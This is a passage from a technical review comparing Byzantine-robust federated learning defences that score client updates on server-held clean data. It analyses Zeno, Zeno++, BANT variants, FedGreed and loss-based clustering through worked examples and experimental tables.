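| 100 | 16% | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The plain mean would give 0.2 with 8 reversed clients and −0.2 with 12, so testing on even one validation example per round is better than not testing. This assumes that the server draws a new batch each round and that Byzantine clients don't try to exploit the noise.

A fixed threshold does worse than ranking when most clients are honest. If the server averaged every update that scored above zero, a wrong judgement would leave it with only the 8 reversed updates, and the model would move by −g instead of −g/3. With 4 validation examples, the average update would be 0.16g with the threshold and 0.44g with ranking.

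Ranking also benefits from scoring all the updates on the same examples. If an unlucky batch lowers every score by 0.02, the order stays the same, but a threshold at zero may reject every honest client. The benefit is largest when the updates affect individual examples in similar ways. Suppose a harmful update raises the loss by 0.01 on average, and its effects on individual examples have a correlation of 0.9 with those of an honest update. On 4 examples, the harmful update outranks the honest one about 19% of the time, while the honest one scores below zero 42% of the time. On 100 examples, the ranking is almost always right, but the threshold still rejects the honest update 16% of the time.

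Scoring both updates on the same examples doesn't help against a reversed gradient, because it lowers the loss on exactly the examples where the honest update raises it. A small batch can reliably detect the reversal only if the gap between the two updates is wide. If the average change in loss were 0.1 instead of 0.01, scoring on 4 examples would rank the two updates in the wrong order only about 2% of the time. Crude attacks early in training, when gradients are large, probably produce gaps this wide.

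Zeno++ reuses one validation gradient for several updates. If an unlucky batch produces a gradient that points the wrong way, the server may reject honest updates and accept harmful ones until it draws another batch. If the server waits for ten accepted updates before drawing again, it may keep a bad batch longer than a good one, because fewer honest updates pass.

### Why loss needs fewer examples than accuracy

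Accuracy changes only when answers switch between right and wrong, so detecting a small improvement takes more examples with accuracy than with loss. Suppose an update corrects an average of 2 answers in every 1,000 and makes 1 correct answer wrong. On a batch of 100 examples, accuracy stays the same about three-quarters of the time, and the server can't use it to judge the update. Even on 1,000 examples, accuracy stays the same about 21% of the time and falls about 18% of the time.

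The method in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (2026) has to allow for these steps. The server measures how each update changes accuracy on 1,000 examples, subtracts the median change for the round, and divides by a measure of how much the clients differ. If, for example, six of ten updates leave accuracy unchanged, this measure is zero, so the method sets a minimum divisor of 0.001, the smallest possible nonzero change in accuracy. An update that results in one fewer correct answer then scores −1, and one that results in six fewer scores −6, the lowest score the method allows.

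A few examples can dominate the average loss. If the model's probability for a correct label falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the loss on that example rises by about 2.3. In a batch of 100, this raises the average by 0.023, enough to hide a 0.01 improvement from the other examples, even though the model almost certainly got this example wrong both before and after. A mislabelled validation example could have this effect repeatedly.

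### What happened when experimenters changed the amount of data

In the label-flipping runs where Zeno worked with a single validation example, Xie and colleagues also tried larger batches, which improved convergence only slightly.

This was an easy test because only 8 of the 20 clients were faulty, and the plain mean still works with that many. A server that discarded updates at random would therefore probably have made progress too. The result shows that a noisy score did no serious harm, but not how much the score helped. Runs with 12 faulty clients would have been more informative, because the plain mean fails with that many.

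Molodtsov and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and varied the size of the fixed validation set from 100 to 1,000 images. They tested their two weighting methods, BANT and AutoBANT, and a third called SimBANT. AutoBANT searches for the best weights, while SimBANT bases them on the updated model's outputs. BANT and SimBANT carry over part of the previous round's weights.

| Validation images | BANT and SimBANT | AutoBANT |
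|---|---|---|
| 100 | Stable | Fails to converge |
| 150–200 | Stable | Converges less steadily |
| 250–1,000 | Stable | Performs well, with some fluctuation |

Molodtsov and colleagues explain that with few examples, AutoBANT's search fits noise in the validation loss. A server that searches many combinations for the lowest loss tends to find one that suits those particular images, for the same reason that the lower of two noisy estimates tends to be too low. The number of examples a server needs therefore depends both on how noisy each score is and on how freely the server can choose. Because these methods use the whole set in every round, the experiment changed the set size and the batch size together, so its results don't show their separate effects.

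Lakas and Ferrag (2026) tested much larger validation sets, but for a different purpose. Their method, VARS-FL, assumes all clients are honest and uses validation scores to choose clients that will help the model learn faster. They trained a small network to sort internet traffic into 15 classes, 14 of them types of attack, with 10 of 100 clients taking part in each round. The server measures how much each participant's model lowers the validation loss and averages that client's last five scores. It then favours clients with high averages and gives some credit for how often they have taken part.

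They compared two validation sets. One had 110,407 examples, with classes in their natural proportions, and the other had 2,250 examples, 150 from each class. The table gives the average results over three runs on the same test data.

| Measure | 110,407 examples, natural mix | 2,250 examples, equal classes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8185 | 0.8161 |
| F1 score, averaged over classes | 0.6422 | 0.6374 |
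| Precision | 0.8026 | 0.7391 |
| Loss | 0.4937 | 0.4888 |

Lakas and Ferrag write that every measure changed by less than one percentage point, but precision, the share of the model's predictions for a class that are correct, fell by more than six. This could be chance, since there were only three runs and the standard deviation was four to five points. The other results suggest that a validation set about 49 times smaller was nearly as useful. But the class mix changed along with the size, so a benefit from equal classes could have offset some of the harm from having fewer examples.

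The class mix of the validation set can determine whether an update appears to help or harm the model, because an update can improve one class and worsen another. Suppose it lowers the loss by 0.1 on class A and raises it by 0.05 on class B. The average loss falls by 0.085 if A makes up 90% of the validation set, but rises by 0.035 if A makes up 10%. Lakas and Ferrag argue that the mix matters little because the score is the difference between two losses on the same data, so any bias largely cancels. This is true of a bias that affects both losses equally, but the class mix can affect them differently. They acknowledge that the set must cover every class, because the server may otherwise undervalue clients that hold the missing ones.

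Using equal numbers of examples from each class makes this coverage possible with less data. The rarest attack makes up about 0.1% of the traffic, so a random set of 100 examples would have about a 90% chance of containing none of it. A server that needs to judge updates on rare classes should therefore choose the number of examples per class as well as the total.

VARS-FL provides only indirect evidence about defence against Byzantine clients. If it misjudges an honest client, the server may choose a less useful client in a later round, whereas the same error with a Byzantine client could let a harmful update into the model.

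### What a larger batch costs

The server's work is roughly proportional to the number of updates it scores times the number of examples in the batch. The table uses the settings from the main experiments.

| Method | Examples per score | Work on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Zeno | 4 | 21 × 4 = 84 loss evaluations per round |
| LFR | 100 | 101 × 100 = 10,100 loss evaluations per round |
| Zeno++ | 128 | 12.8 gradients per accepted update |
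| VARS-FL | 110,407 | About 1.2 million loss evaluations per round |

Zeno++ computes 128 gradients for each batch but spreads this work over ten accepted updates. A gradient takes roughly three times as much computation as a loss evaluation, so this is equivalent to about 38 loss evaluations per accepted update. Xie and colleagues point out that using a smaller batch or refreshing it less often reduces the work but makes the validation gradient less accurate. They found that refreshing less often slowed convergence, but did not vary the batch size in their sensitivity tests.

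With the large validation set, the server in VARS-FL does about four times as much work as the clients, though Lakas and Ferrag describe the extra work as modest compared with the clients' training. Ten average clients, each making three passes through 3,250 examples, compute about 97,500 gradients per round, equivalent to roughly 290,000 loss evaluations. With the smaller set, the server needs only about 25,000 evaluations, less than a tenth of the clients' work.

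Such counts are an imperfect guide to running time. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Molodtsov and colleagues, BANT's 5,500 loss evaluations per round should have added about 4% to the computation of ten clients that each trained on 5,000 images, but the measured time per round rose 65%, from 17.8 to 29.3 seconds. On heart recordings, with 100 validation examples, it rose only 12%. The team simulated all the clients on one machine, so these times don't show how much scoring would lengthen a round if clients trained in parallel while the server waited to score them. They still suggest that a server operator should time the whole procedure before choosing a batch size.

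### A fresh batch or the same examples every round?

Drawing a fresh batch each round lets some errors cancel over time, because an honest client that looks harmful on one batch may not on the next. Fresh batches also make it harder for a Byzantine client to tailor its update to the test, although colluding clients can still exploit a very small batch.

However, fresh batches from a small set provide only limited new information. In the illustration with a standard deviation of 0.1, a batch of 128 has noise of about 0.009. If the server draws its batches from a set of 2,500, about 0.002 of error comes from the set itself. This error is the same in every round, so it doesn't average out. If the server scores similar updates each round, the average error from drawing batches also falls to 0.002 after about 20 rounds.

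Zeno's theory avoids this limit by assuming that the server can always draw new examples from the true distribution. For clients that hold different data, Xie and colleagues suggest volunteer computing, in which a coordinator distributes a dataset it already holds in full. In most federated learning, the server has no such dataset to draw from.

Using the whole validation set every round gives the least noisy individual scores and a consistent measure of progress, which the convergence proof by Molodtsov and colleagues requires. But the errors in that sample bias the scores in the same direction every round, so the server may gradually favour updates that suit its own examples. Averaging a client's scores over several rounds, as VARS-FL does, reduces the noise from that client's training but not the error from a fixed validation set.

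A server can combine some of the advantages by drawing fresh batches from the largest clean set it can obtain, as Zeno++ does. When only a few hundred examples are available, using all of them usually works better against crude faults, because small batches leave out useful information. In either case, the server should keep some clean examples out of the scoring. If the loss keeps falling on the scoring set but rises on those examples, the server is probably fitting the model to its own validation data.

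## How many updates should be kept, and how strict should the cut-off be?

Even with accurate scores, the server needs a rule for which updates to keep. In Zeno, the operator sets the number of updates to discard, b, before training starts. In Zeno++, the operator instead sets the lowest acceptable score. Either rule can accept harmful updates or discard honest ones.

### Discarding too few or too many

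If b is smaller than q, at least q − b Byzantine updates enter the average even if the ranking is perfect. Suppose 8 of 20 clients are Byzantine and b is 6. With a perfect ranking, the server keeps 12 honest updates and 2 Byzantine ones. If the honest updates are g and the Byzantine ones are −g, the average is 0.71g and training slows down. If the Byzantine ones are −10g, the average is −0.57g and the model moves in the wrong direction. The magnitude penalty affects only the ranking, so nothing limits the size of an update once the server has kept it.

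If b is larger than q, the server discards honest updates and has fewer left to average out the noise. Xie and colleagues' convergence bound for Zeno includes a residual error that does not shrink with more training. It is 2V times the factor (b − q + 1)(m − q)/(m − b)², where V is the variance of an honest gradient. The table evaluates it for 20 clients, 8 of them Byzantine. For comparison, the last column illustrates the squared error if the server discarded all 8 Byzantine updates and picked the other b − 8 to discard at random from the honest ones.

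| Trim count b | Updates kept | Factor | Residual in the bound | Error with random surplus discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 0.083 | 0.17V | 0.083V |
| 12 | 8 | 0.94 | 1.9V | 0.125V |
| 16 | 4 | 6.75 | 13.5V | 0.25V |

In the published bound, doubling b from 8 to 16 makes the residual 81 times larger. Molodtsov and colleagues dispute the proof, so the bound is not an established limit on the error.

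The bound also overstates the noise from a high b. It covers the worst possible choice of honest updates, and it is loose even for that case. The squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors, which limits the noise at b = 16 to 3V instead of 13.5V. With no Byzantine clients, the bound's factor rises from 0.05 at b = 0 to 0.39 at b = 4, yet Zeno with b = 4 converged as fast as the mean in the fault-free experiment.

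For clients with different data, Xie and colleagues give another bound, which contains the term 4bG/m, where G is an upper limit on the expected squared length of an honest gradient. With m = 20 clients, this term reaches G at b = 5. The squared length of the true gradient can't exceed G, so the bound gives no information about how well training works when b is 5 or more.

### Is Zeno sensitive to the trim count?

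Xie and colleagues varied b and ρ in runs where 8 of 20 clients trained on flipped labels, and concluded that Zeno was robust to different choices of both. But the plain mean also coped with 8 such clients, so a poor choice of b was unlikely to do much damage in these runs.

Molodtsov and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a network to detect atrial fibrillation in heart recordings from five hospitals, with each hospital as one client, and set b to 2, 3 or 4. The table gives the G-mean, the square root of sensitivity times specificity. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that misses every case or flags every patient.

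| Attack | Byzantine clients out of 5 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.921 | 0.953 | 0.860 |
| Updates that mimic the majority | 2 | 0.010 | 0.946 | 0.930 |
| Flipped labels | 3 | 0.014 | 0.950 | 0.735 |
| Random gradients | 3 | 0.163 | 0.954 | 0.824 |
| Honest average times −0.5 | 4 | 0.102 | 0.945 | 0.930 |

Discarding too few updates was much worse than discarding too many. With flipped labels, setting b one too low made the detector useless, while setting it one too high lowered the G-mean from 0.950 to 0.735.

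The condition that b must be at least q did not predict every result. With four Byzantine clients and b = 3, the server had to keep at least one Byzantine update, but the detector still worked. The Byzantine update may have shrunk the average without reversing its direction. For example, if the server keeps one honest update, g, and one Byzantine update, −0.5g, the average is 0.25g. With b = 2, it keeps a second Byzantine update and the average is zero.

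The failure with two Byzantine clients and b = 2 is harder to explain, because b was large enough. Byzantine updates that resemble honest ones can outrank some of them, especially when the server has only 100 validation examples from an outside dataset. This is consistent with the ranking lemma, which guarantees only that such updates score well on the batch. Molodtsov and colleagues do not explain why discarding one more update solved the problem.

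The two papers agree that Zeno can work with a suitable b, even when most clients are faulty. They disagree about how sensitive Zeno is to b, probably largely because their tests differed. Changing b by one affects 5% of the updates when there are 20 clients and 20% when there are five. Molodtsov and colleagues also used stronger attacks, and Byzantine clients were the majority in three of the four.

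Their CIFAR-10 comparison is less informative about Zeno. They set b to 3 with 10 clients, but every attack involved at least 4 Byzantine clients, and Zeno requires b to be at least the number of Byzantine clients. Zeno's accuracy fell to 10%, no better than random guessing, in four of the seven attacks. In one of these four, five clients sent the honest average times −0.5, and plain averaging still reached 83%. A perfect ranking with b = 3 would have beaten plain averaging, so the low trim count cannot be the only reason Zeno failed there, and either the ranking or the implementation must also have gone wrong.

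### Two effects of the magnitude penalty

The convergence theorem sets the magnitude penalty ρ to βγ²/2, where β is larger for a less convex loss. But a larger ρ makes the score less responsive to the fall in loss, so a smaller ρ is better for ranking updates.

Suppose the true gradient has squared length 1 and noise adds 9 to the squared length of an honest client's gradient. With γ = 0.1, the expected fall in loss is about 0.1. At the value Xie and colleagues used, ρ = 0.0005, the penalty is only 0.005. If the curvature required β = 10, ρ would be 0.05 and the penalty 0.5, so a typical honest update would score about −0.4.

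Byzantine clients could then stop the training by sending zero updates, which always score 0. If 12 of 20 clients did this and b were 12, the server would keep eight zero updates and discard every honest update with a negative score, so the model would not change.

A lower learning rate reduces the conflict, because the ratio of ρ to γ is βγ/2. With γ = 0.01 and β = 10, the expected fall in loss is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.005, so a typical honest update scores above zero again. But each step is then a tenth as long.

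### How strict should the threshold be?

Zeno++ has three settings that affect which updates pass: the tolerance ε, the penalty ρ, and k, the number of updates the server accepts before refreshing its validation gradient. Xie and colleagues measured how many passes through the training data the model needed to reach a training loss of 0.2 when 4 or 6 of 10 clients reversed their gradients.

| Setting | Expected effect of a higher value | Effect on training speed |
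|---|---|---|
| ε | More honest and Byzantine updates pass | Little |
| ρ | Fewer updates pass, but each is more useful | Slower |
| k | Less work for the server, but an older validation gradient | Slower |

The small effect of ε is plausible, because the tolerance matters most when steps are short. But the experiment measured the time to reach a fixed loss, so it provides little evidence about late training. It also did not include attackers who aim to score just above the threshold.

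In the theory, a larger ρ speeds up convergence. The result for ρ seems to contradict this because the theory counts only accepted updates, whereas an operator also has to wait for the rejected ones. Suppose the cosine between an honest update and the validation gradient is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0, raising ρ from 0.002 to 0.01 raises the lowest accepted cosine from 0.02 to 0.1. The average accepted update then lowers the validation loss about twice as much, but only 5% of honest updates pass instead of 50%, so progress per update received falls by more than three-quarters.

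Xie and colleagues suggest setting k to the number of clients, so that the server refreshes its gradient about once in the time it expects each client to send one update.

Zeno++ rejected half of the honest updates on CIFAR-10. If ten clients each send one update a minute, the server receives 600 an hour. With no Byzantine clients, it would accept 300 of them at that rejection rate, or one every 12 seconds. With eight Byzantine clients, only 120 of the 600 updates would be honest, and the server would accept 60 of those, or one a minute. At the 99.8% false rejection rate measured for Kardam in a similar setting, it would accept one honest update about every four hours.

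The operator would need twice as many honest clients or twice as much time to make up for the lost updates. The CIFAR-10 runs with mostly honest clients suggest that the real slowdown may be smaller, but the clients still used computing time and battery power on the rejected updates.

### A fixed count or a fixed threshold?

In Zeno's failure model, the set of Byzantine clients can change every round, but the number of updates discarded, b, is fixed and so must cover the worst round. Suppose 12 of 20 clients are Byzantine in one round out of ten and none are in the others. With b = 12, the server discards 108 of the 188 honest updates over those ten rounds, or 57%, even if it ranks every update correctly. This is a larger share than Zeno++ rejected in most of its tests, although Zeno still takes a step every round and loses only the benefit of averaging more updates.

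A threshold adapts to the number of Byzantine clients because it doesn't require the server to reject anyone. The following illustration compares a threshold with a fixed count for 20 clients, where honest clients send g and Byzantine clients send −g. The fixed count is b = 8, with a perfect ranking. The threshold rejects half of the honest updates and accepts a tenth of the Byzantine ones.

| Byzantine clients | Kept with fixed count | Average | Kept with threshold | Average |
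|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 honest | g | 10 honest | g |
| 8 | 12 honest | g | 6 honest, 0.8 Byzantine | 0.76g |
| 12 | 8 honest, 4 Byzantine | 0.33g | 4 honest, 1.2 Byzantine | 0.54g |
| 16 | 4 honest, 8 Byzantine | −0.33g | 2 honest, 1.6 Byzantine | 0.11g |

The fixed count does better until the number of Byzantine clients exceeds b, and then gets worse quickly. The threshold discards more honest updates but gets worse gradually. In practice, the threshold's error rates would also vary from one validation batch to the next.

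A server could combine the two by discarding the lowest b updates and then rejecting any remaining update that scores far below zero. This would protect the model in rounds with more than b crude attackers, but it would also cause some extra false rejections. Xie and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Choosing a cut-off without knowing q

An operator can start with the largest share of clients that could plausibly be Byzantine, but b has to be higher than that share of a round because the number of Byzantine clients varies from round to round. If a fifth of a large pool is Byzantine and the server picks 20 clients at random, a round contains four Byzantine clients on average. By the binomial distribution, b = 4 would be too low in 37% of rounds, and b = 8 in about 1%.

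When in doubt, setting b too high is safer than setting it too low. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, proved a similar asymmetry for rules that compare updates with one another and rely on an honest majority. The error can be arbitrarily large if the operator underestimates q. Overestimating q keeps the error limited, but the best achievable bound grows in proportion to b/(m − q − b), where b is now the number of Byzantine clients the rule is built to tolerate.

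Overestimating the number of malicious clients does harm even when nobody attacks. Suppose all 20 clients are honest, and 12 send updates that leave a parameter at 0 while 8 send updates that move it to 1. The average is 0.4, but a rule built to tolerate 8 Byzantine clients has to return 0, because the 8 might be malicious. Zeno's validation data doesn't solve this problem. Even if 0.4 were the best value on that data, leaving the parameter at 0 would score better than moving it to 1, so a server with b = 8 would discard all 8 updates that move it.

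Some defences assume the worst in every round. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that their rule, which ignores updates too far from its current estimate of the average, stayed robust when they always assumed that about half of the clients were Byzantine. Half is a natural limit for a rule that compares updates with one another, but it doesn't apply to a server with validation data. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) assumes only one honest client per round and uses only the updates with the best loss on the server's data.

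The equivalent for Zeno is b = m − 1, which keeps a single update. This can hurt performance. On the heart recordings, with five clients and no attack, the G-mean was 0.860 when the server kept one update and 0.953 when it kept two. A high b does less harm when many clients take part and their data is similar. With 100 clients and b = 40, the server still averages 60 updates, and when Valadi and colleagues removed 40% of clients every round in a test without attacks, accuracy barely fell.

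Before training, an operator can measure how much different values of b slow learning by simulating honest clients on clean data. The largest b that keeps training acceptably fast is a reasonable choice, provided it is at least as large as the plausible number of attackers.

Zeno++ does not need an estimate of q, but the operator still has to choose ρ and ε. To check these values, the server can compute extra gradients on clean examples outside the validation batch and count how many fail the test. It can compute some of these gradients on older versions of the model to imitate delay. If most of the gradients fail, the threshold is too strict. Updates from real clients will probably fail more often, because their data differs from the server's.

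## Do weights or searched subsets do better than a fixed cut-off?

A Zeno server discards b updates in every round, even when the scores suggest that more than b clients are faulty, or that none are. Several later methods also test updates on clean data, but some use the scores to weight each update, and others use them to choose a set of updates to average, whose size can change from round to round.

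An early example is *ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2021), in which the server uses clean data to maintain a reputation score for each client and weights the updates by those scores. A variant that takes less computation adds only one inner product per update. The convergence proof allows any number of Byzantine clients but covers only strongly convex losses and clients that multiply their gradients by a random factor.

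### BANT: weights from the fall in loss

Molodtsov and colleagues designed BANT, short for "Byzantine antidote", to need only one honest client. The server holds a fixed set of clean examples and does the following in each round:

1. It measures how much each update, applied alone, would lower the loss on those examples. An update that would raise the loss counts as zero.
2. It divides each fall by the sum of all the falls, so that the clients' shares add up to 1. If no update lowers the loss, every client gets an equal share.
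3. It sets each client's weight to (1 − λ) times its previous weight plus λ times its new share. The smoothing parameter λ is between 0 and 1, and was 0.5 in the experiments.
4. It leaves out every update that would raise the loss, whatever the client's weight, and moves the model by γ times the weighted sum of the rest.

Suppose two of ten clients are honest and send the gradient g, while the other eight send −g. Every client starts with a weight of 0.1. Each honest client gets a share of 0.5 in the first round, so with λ = 0.5 its weight rises to 0.3. The server leaves out the other eight updates but doesn't redistribute their weight, so the model moves by 0.6 of an honest step. It moves by 0.8 of a step in the second round and 0.9 in the third. BANT therefore excludes the attackers' updates immediately but takes a few rounds to return to full-size steps.

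Smoothing helps honest clients because noisy gradients can give even a good client a bad round. With λ = 0.5, that client still keeps half its former weight. Molodtsov and colleagues also suggest that smoothing prevents training from stopping when every update raises the loss, but in that case step 4 leaves out all the updates, so the model doesn't change until a later round brings a useful one.

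The risk is that a Byzantine client also keeps the weight it has earned. Step 4 blocks an update that raises the loss on the server's examples, but not one that lowers it very slightly. For example, a client with a weight of 0.4 that sends an almost useless update still has a weight of about 0.2 afterward, although its share for that round is close to zero.

Like Zeno, BANT scores updates separately but applies them together, which can cause problems. In the earlier example with the loss (x² − 1)², BANT would give the updates −5 and 15 equal weights, and their average would raise the loss. BANT has no magnitude penalty to discourage this.

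### AUTOBANT: testing the combined step

AUTOBANT, by the same team, searches for the weights that give the lowest loss on the server's examples after the combined step. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The server can give a harmful update a weight close to zero, so it doesn't need a separate rule for rejecting clients.

In the example with −5 and 15, the best choice is to put all the weight on either update, which brings the loss to zero, but the server still has to find those weights. A search that starts from equal weights would begin at x = 0 and stay there, because the loss has no slope at that point. In a real network, noise would probably keep the search from stopping at exactly such a point, but the search can still settle on poor weights.

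Molodtsov and colleagues use mirror descent, which repeatedly multiplies the weight of each client's update by a factor that depends on whether giving that update more weight would lower the loss. The weights can get very small but never reach zero. They say the small weights left on Byzantine clients contribute to unstable training.

Their third method, SIMBANT, bases the weights on the updated model's outputs. For the heart recordings, the server trains a model of its own and compares each client's predictions with that model's. For CIFAR-10, it compares them with the correct labels. SIMBANT smooths the weights over rounds but has no rule that excludes updates.

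### What the two theorems guarantee

Both theorems limit the average squared length of the true gradient over T rounds, provided that γ is at most 1/(13L), where L is the smoothness constant. Write f_S for the loss on the server's N fixed examples, V for the maximum variance of an honest gradient, and q for the largest number of Byzantine clients in any round. For BANT, the limit is

[4m/(λ(m − q))] × [f_S(x₀) − f_S(x\*)]/(γT) + 6LγV + 3D + 4ζ(N)

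and for AUTOBANT it is

4[f_S(x₀) − f_S(x\*)]/(γT) + 6LγV/(m − q) + 3D + 2ζ(N) + 4δ/γ

Here x₀ is the starting model and x\* is the model with the lowest f_S. D measures how much honest clients' gradients differ because their data differs. ζ(N) is the error from using a finite sample, and neither it nor D shrinks with more rounds. Because f_S stays the same throughout training, the proofs avoid the error in Zeno's proof.

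BANT's theorem requires f_S to be convex, so that a weighted average of helpful updates cannot raise f_S. The first part of the limit grows when most clients are Byzantine, because the honest ones may receive only a small part of the new weight. With ten clients, eight of them Byzantine, and λ = 0.5, this part is ten times as large as AUTOBANT's. A smaller λ increases it further. The theorem therefore shows the drawback of smoothing but not the stability that Molodtsov and colleagues report in practice.

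AUTOBANT's theorem allows non-convex losses. The weights available to the server include equal weights for the honest clients and zero for the others. The best weights must do at least as well as these on f_S, so the limit resembles the one for training with only honest clients.

The theorem assumes, however, that the server's search comes within δ of the lowest possible loss. The error term 4δ/γ grows as the learning rate γ shrinks, and is 0.4 when δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.01. The published version, *Bant*, drops this term by assuming an exact search. Molodtsov and colleagues cite a result that the search requires work of order log(m)/δ², but this applies to convex problems. For a neural network, the loss is generally not a convex function of the weights, so the server has no guarantee of getting close to the best ones.

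### FedGreed: adding clients while the loss falls

*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) chooses how many clients to keep by testing averages of their models. Each client sends its full model after local training, and the server sorts the models by their loss on its clean data, lowest first. The server starts with the best model, averages in the others one at a time in that order, and stops at the first addition that doesn't lower the loss.

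The new model's loss on the server's data is therefore no higher than that of any single honest client's model. Kritharakis and colleagues assume at least one honest client per round, and point out that the server could act as that client by training on some of its clean data. They also assume that the server's loss closely approximates the true loss. They state that the error is bounded for convex and non-convex losses, but omit the theorems and proofs.

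Stopping at the first failure can make the result much worse. Suppose the loss on the server's data is w²/2 and four clients send 1, 1.2, −1.5 and −1.6.

| Models averaged | Average | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.605 |
| 1, 1.2 and −1.5 | 0.233 | 0.027 |
| All four | −0.225 | 0.025 |

The server stops after the second row and keeps the model at 1, although the average of all four is much better. The paper also describes FedGreed as choosing the best of all these averages, which would give −0.225, but the steps it lists stop early. Testing every average would take at most one extra loss evaluation per client.

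The experiments ran for 50 rounds with ten clients whose data had unequal mixes of classes. Attacks began in round 10. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, averaged from that round on and over three runs. In the noise attack, malicious clients added random numbers to their updates. Kritharakis and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the true number of malicious clients.

| Attack | Malicious clients | FedGreed, mild skew | Multi-Krum, mild skew | FedGreed, strong skew | Multi-Krum, strong skew |
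|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 3 | 63.2 | 49.7 | 43.5 | 23.2 |
| Flipped labels | 5 | 61.6 | 22.7 | 37.6 | 20.7 |
| Flipped labels | 8 | 52.5 | 6.3 | 17.4 | 15.3 |
| Noise | 3 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 10.2 | 23.8 |
| Noise | 5 | 61.6 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 16.2 |
| Noise | 8 | 32.8 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.0 |

Without an attack, FedGreed reached about 65% accuracy with mild skew and 51% with strong skew, close to the plain mean. With mild skew, it lost little accuracy until eight clients were malicious. With strong skew, the noise attack reduced its accuracy to the level of random guessing. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, FedGreed reached 19.4% and Multi-Krum 79.8% with strong skew and three clients sending noise.

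Kritharakis and colleagues explain that when the data is very skewed, even the best honest model may make little progress on the server's data, so a malicious model can score just as well. FedGreed always keeps the model with the lowest loss, so if that model is malicious, choosing the number of clients more carefully cannot remove it.

### Splitting the losses into two groups

The same researchers proposed a simpler rule in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, also from August 2025. The server computes one loss per client and uses 2-means clustering on the losses to split the clients into two groups. It starts with the lowest and highest losses as the centres, assigns each client to the nearer centre, and averages the models in the low-loss group.

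This rule always produces two groups. If ten honest clients have losses spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.59, the server discards five of them. A Byzantine client could also help other Byzantine clients get accepted by sending a terrible model. Suppose five honest clients have a loss of 0.5, four Byzantine clients have a loss of 1.5, and a fifth Byzantine client has a loss of 100. The server puts the last client in a group of its own and averages the other nine. FedGreed is less vulnerable to this attack because it would add a model with a loss of 1.5 only if that improved the averaged model.

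The paper tested the rule with five malicious clients out of ten and data split at random, so that honest clients had similar losses. Attacks began in round 15 of 50. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 67.0% without an attack, and clustering kept it between 64.9% and 65.5% with flipped labels, reversed updates or noise. With the plain mean, accuracy fell to 31.8% with flipped labels and below 2% with reversed updates. Multi-Krum did about as well as clustering on CIFAR-10, but with flipped labels on MNIST it reached only 49.8%, while clustering reached 98.4%.

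All the malicious clients in a run used the same attack, so these tests do not cover the case in which one extreme client hides the others. The paper sketches a guarantee only for a server that keeps the single best model, while the clustering rule usually keeps several. The single best model's true loss is at most the average true loss of the honest models, plus twice the largest gap between the server's loss and the true loss. Kritharakis and colleagues later wrote that a theoretical guarantee for the clustering rule requires a known lower limit on the number of honest clients.

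Neither paper compares its rule with Zeno or any other defence that uses clean data. Their baselines only compare client updates with one another, so the results mostly show the value of the server's data. In the FedGreed and clustering experiments, the server had about half of each dataset's test images, or roughly as many images as one client held. A fixed cut-off might have done as well with the same data.

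### How BANT compares with Zeno on heart recordings

Molodtsov and colleagues compared their methods with Zeno on the same heart recordings they used to test Zeno's trim count. Each of the five hospitals had 10,000 to 20,000 records, and the server scored updates on 100 records from PTB-XL, a public dataset. The table again gives the G-mean for atrial fibrillation, averaged over five runs. A perfect detector has a G-mean of 1. In the ALIE attack, Byzantine clients send updates designed to blend in with the majority.

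| Attack | Byzantine clients out of 5 | Zeno, b = 2 | BANT | AUTOBANT | SIMBANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.921 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Flipped labels | 3 | 0.014 | 0.956 | 0.790 | 0.949 |
| Random gradients | 3 | 0.163 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.945 |
| Honest average times −0.5 | 4 | 0.102 | 0.946 | 0.942 | 0.955 |
| ALIE | 2 | 0.010 | 0.947 | 0.892 | 0.946 |

BANT's performance barely dropped under attack. Zeno failed under all four attacks with b = 2, but with b = 3 its G-mean was within 0.006 of BANT's in every test in the table. These results suggest that BANT's main advantage is that the operator doesn't have to choose b, not that weights work much better than a well-chosen cut-off.

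BANT did have a small advantage on the F1 score, which combines sensitivity (the share of true cases that the model detects) with precision. It scored 0.024 to 0.053 higher than Zeno with b = 3 in four of the five tests, but 0.054 lower in the fifth, which had four Byzantine clients.

AUTOBANT performed worse with flipped labels than its G-mean of 0.790 suggests. Its F1 score of only 0.276 and sensitivity of 0.964 imply that only about one in six of the records it flagged were true cases. It did not have the same trouble with two other heart conditions. Under the same attack, its G-mean was 0.886 for first-degree AV block and 0.972 for complete left bundle branch block, both slightly higher than BANT's.

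The results for a fourth condition, premature ventricular complexes, are less reliable. For all three new methods and several baselines, the paper gives the same sensitivity and specificity figures for flipped labels as for reversed gradients. At least one set is probably a copying error.

### The CIFAR-10 comparison

For CIFAR-10, the team divided the training images evenly among ten clients and gave the server 500 separate images. The table compares test accuracy in percent after 200 rounds. Clipping with mixing is a defence that doesn't use clean data. It averages each update with its neighbours, then limits how far any of the results can pull the overall average.

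| Attack | Byzantine clients out of 10 | Plain averaging | Clipping with mixing | BANT | AUTOBANT | SIMBANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.2 | 91.5 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| Reversed gradients | 4 | 62.4 | 82.3 | 85.6 | 83.9 | 85.2 |
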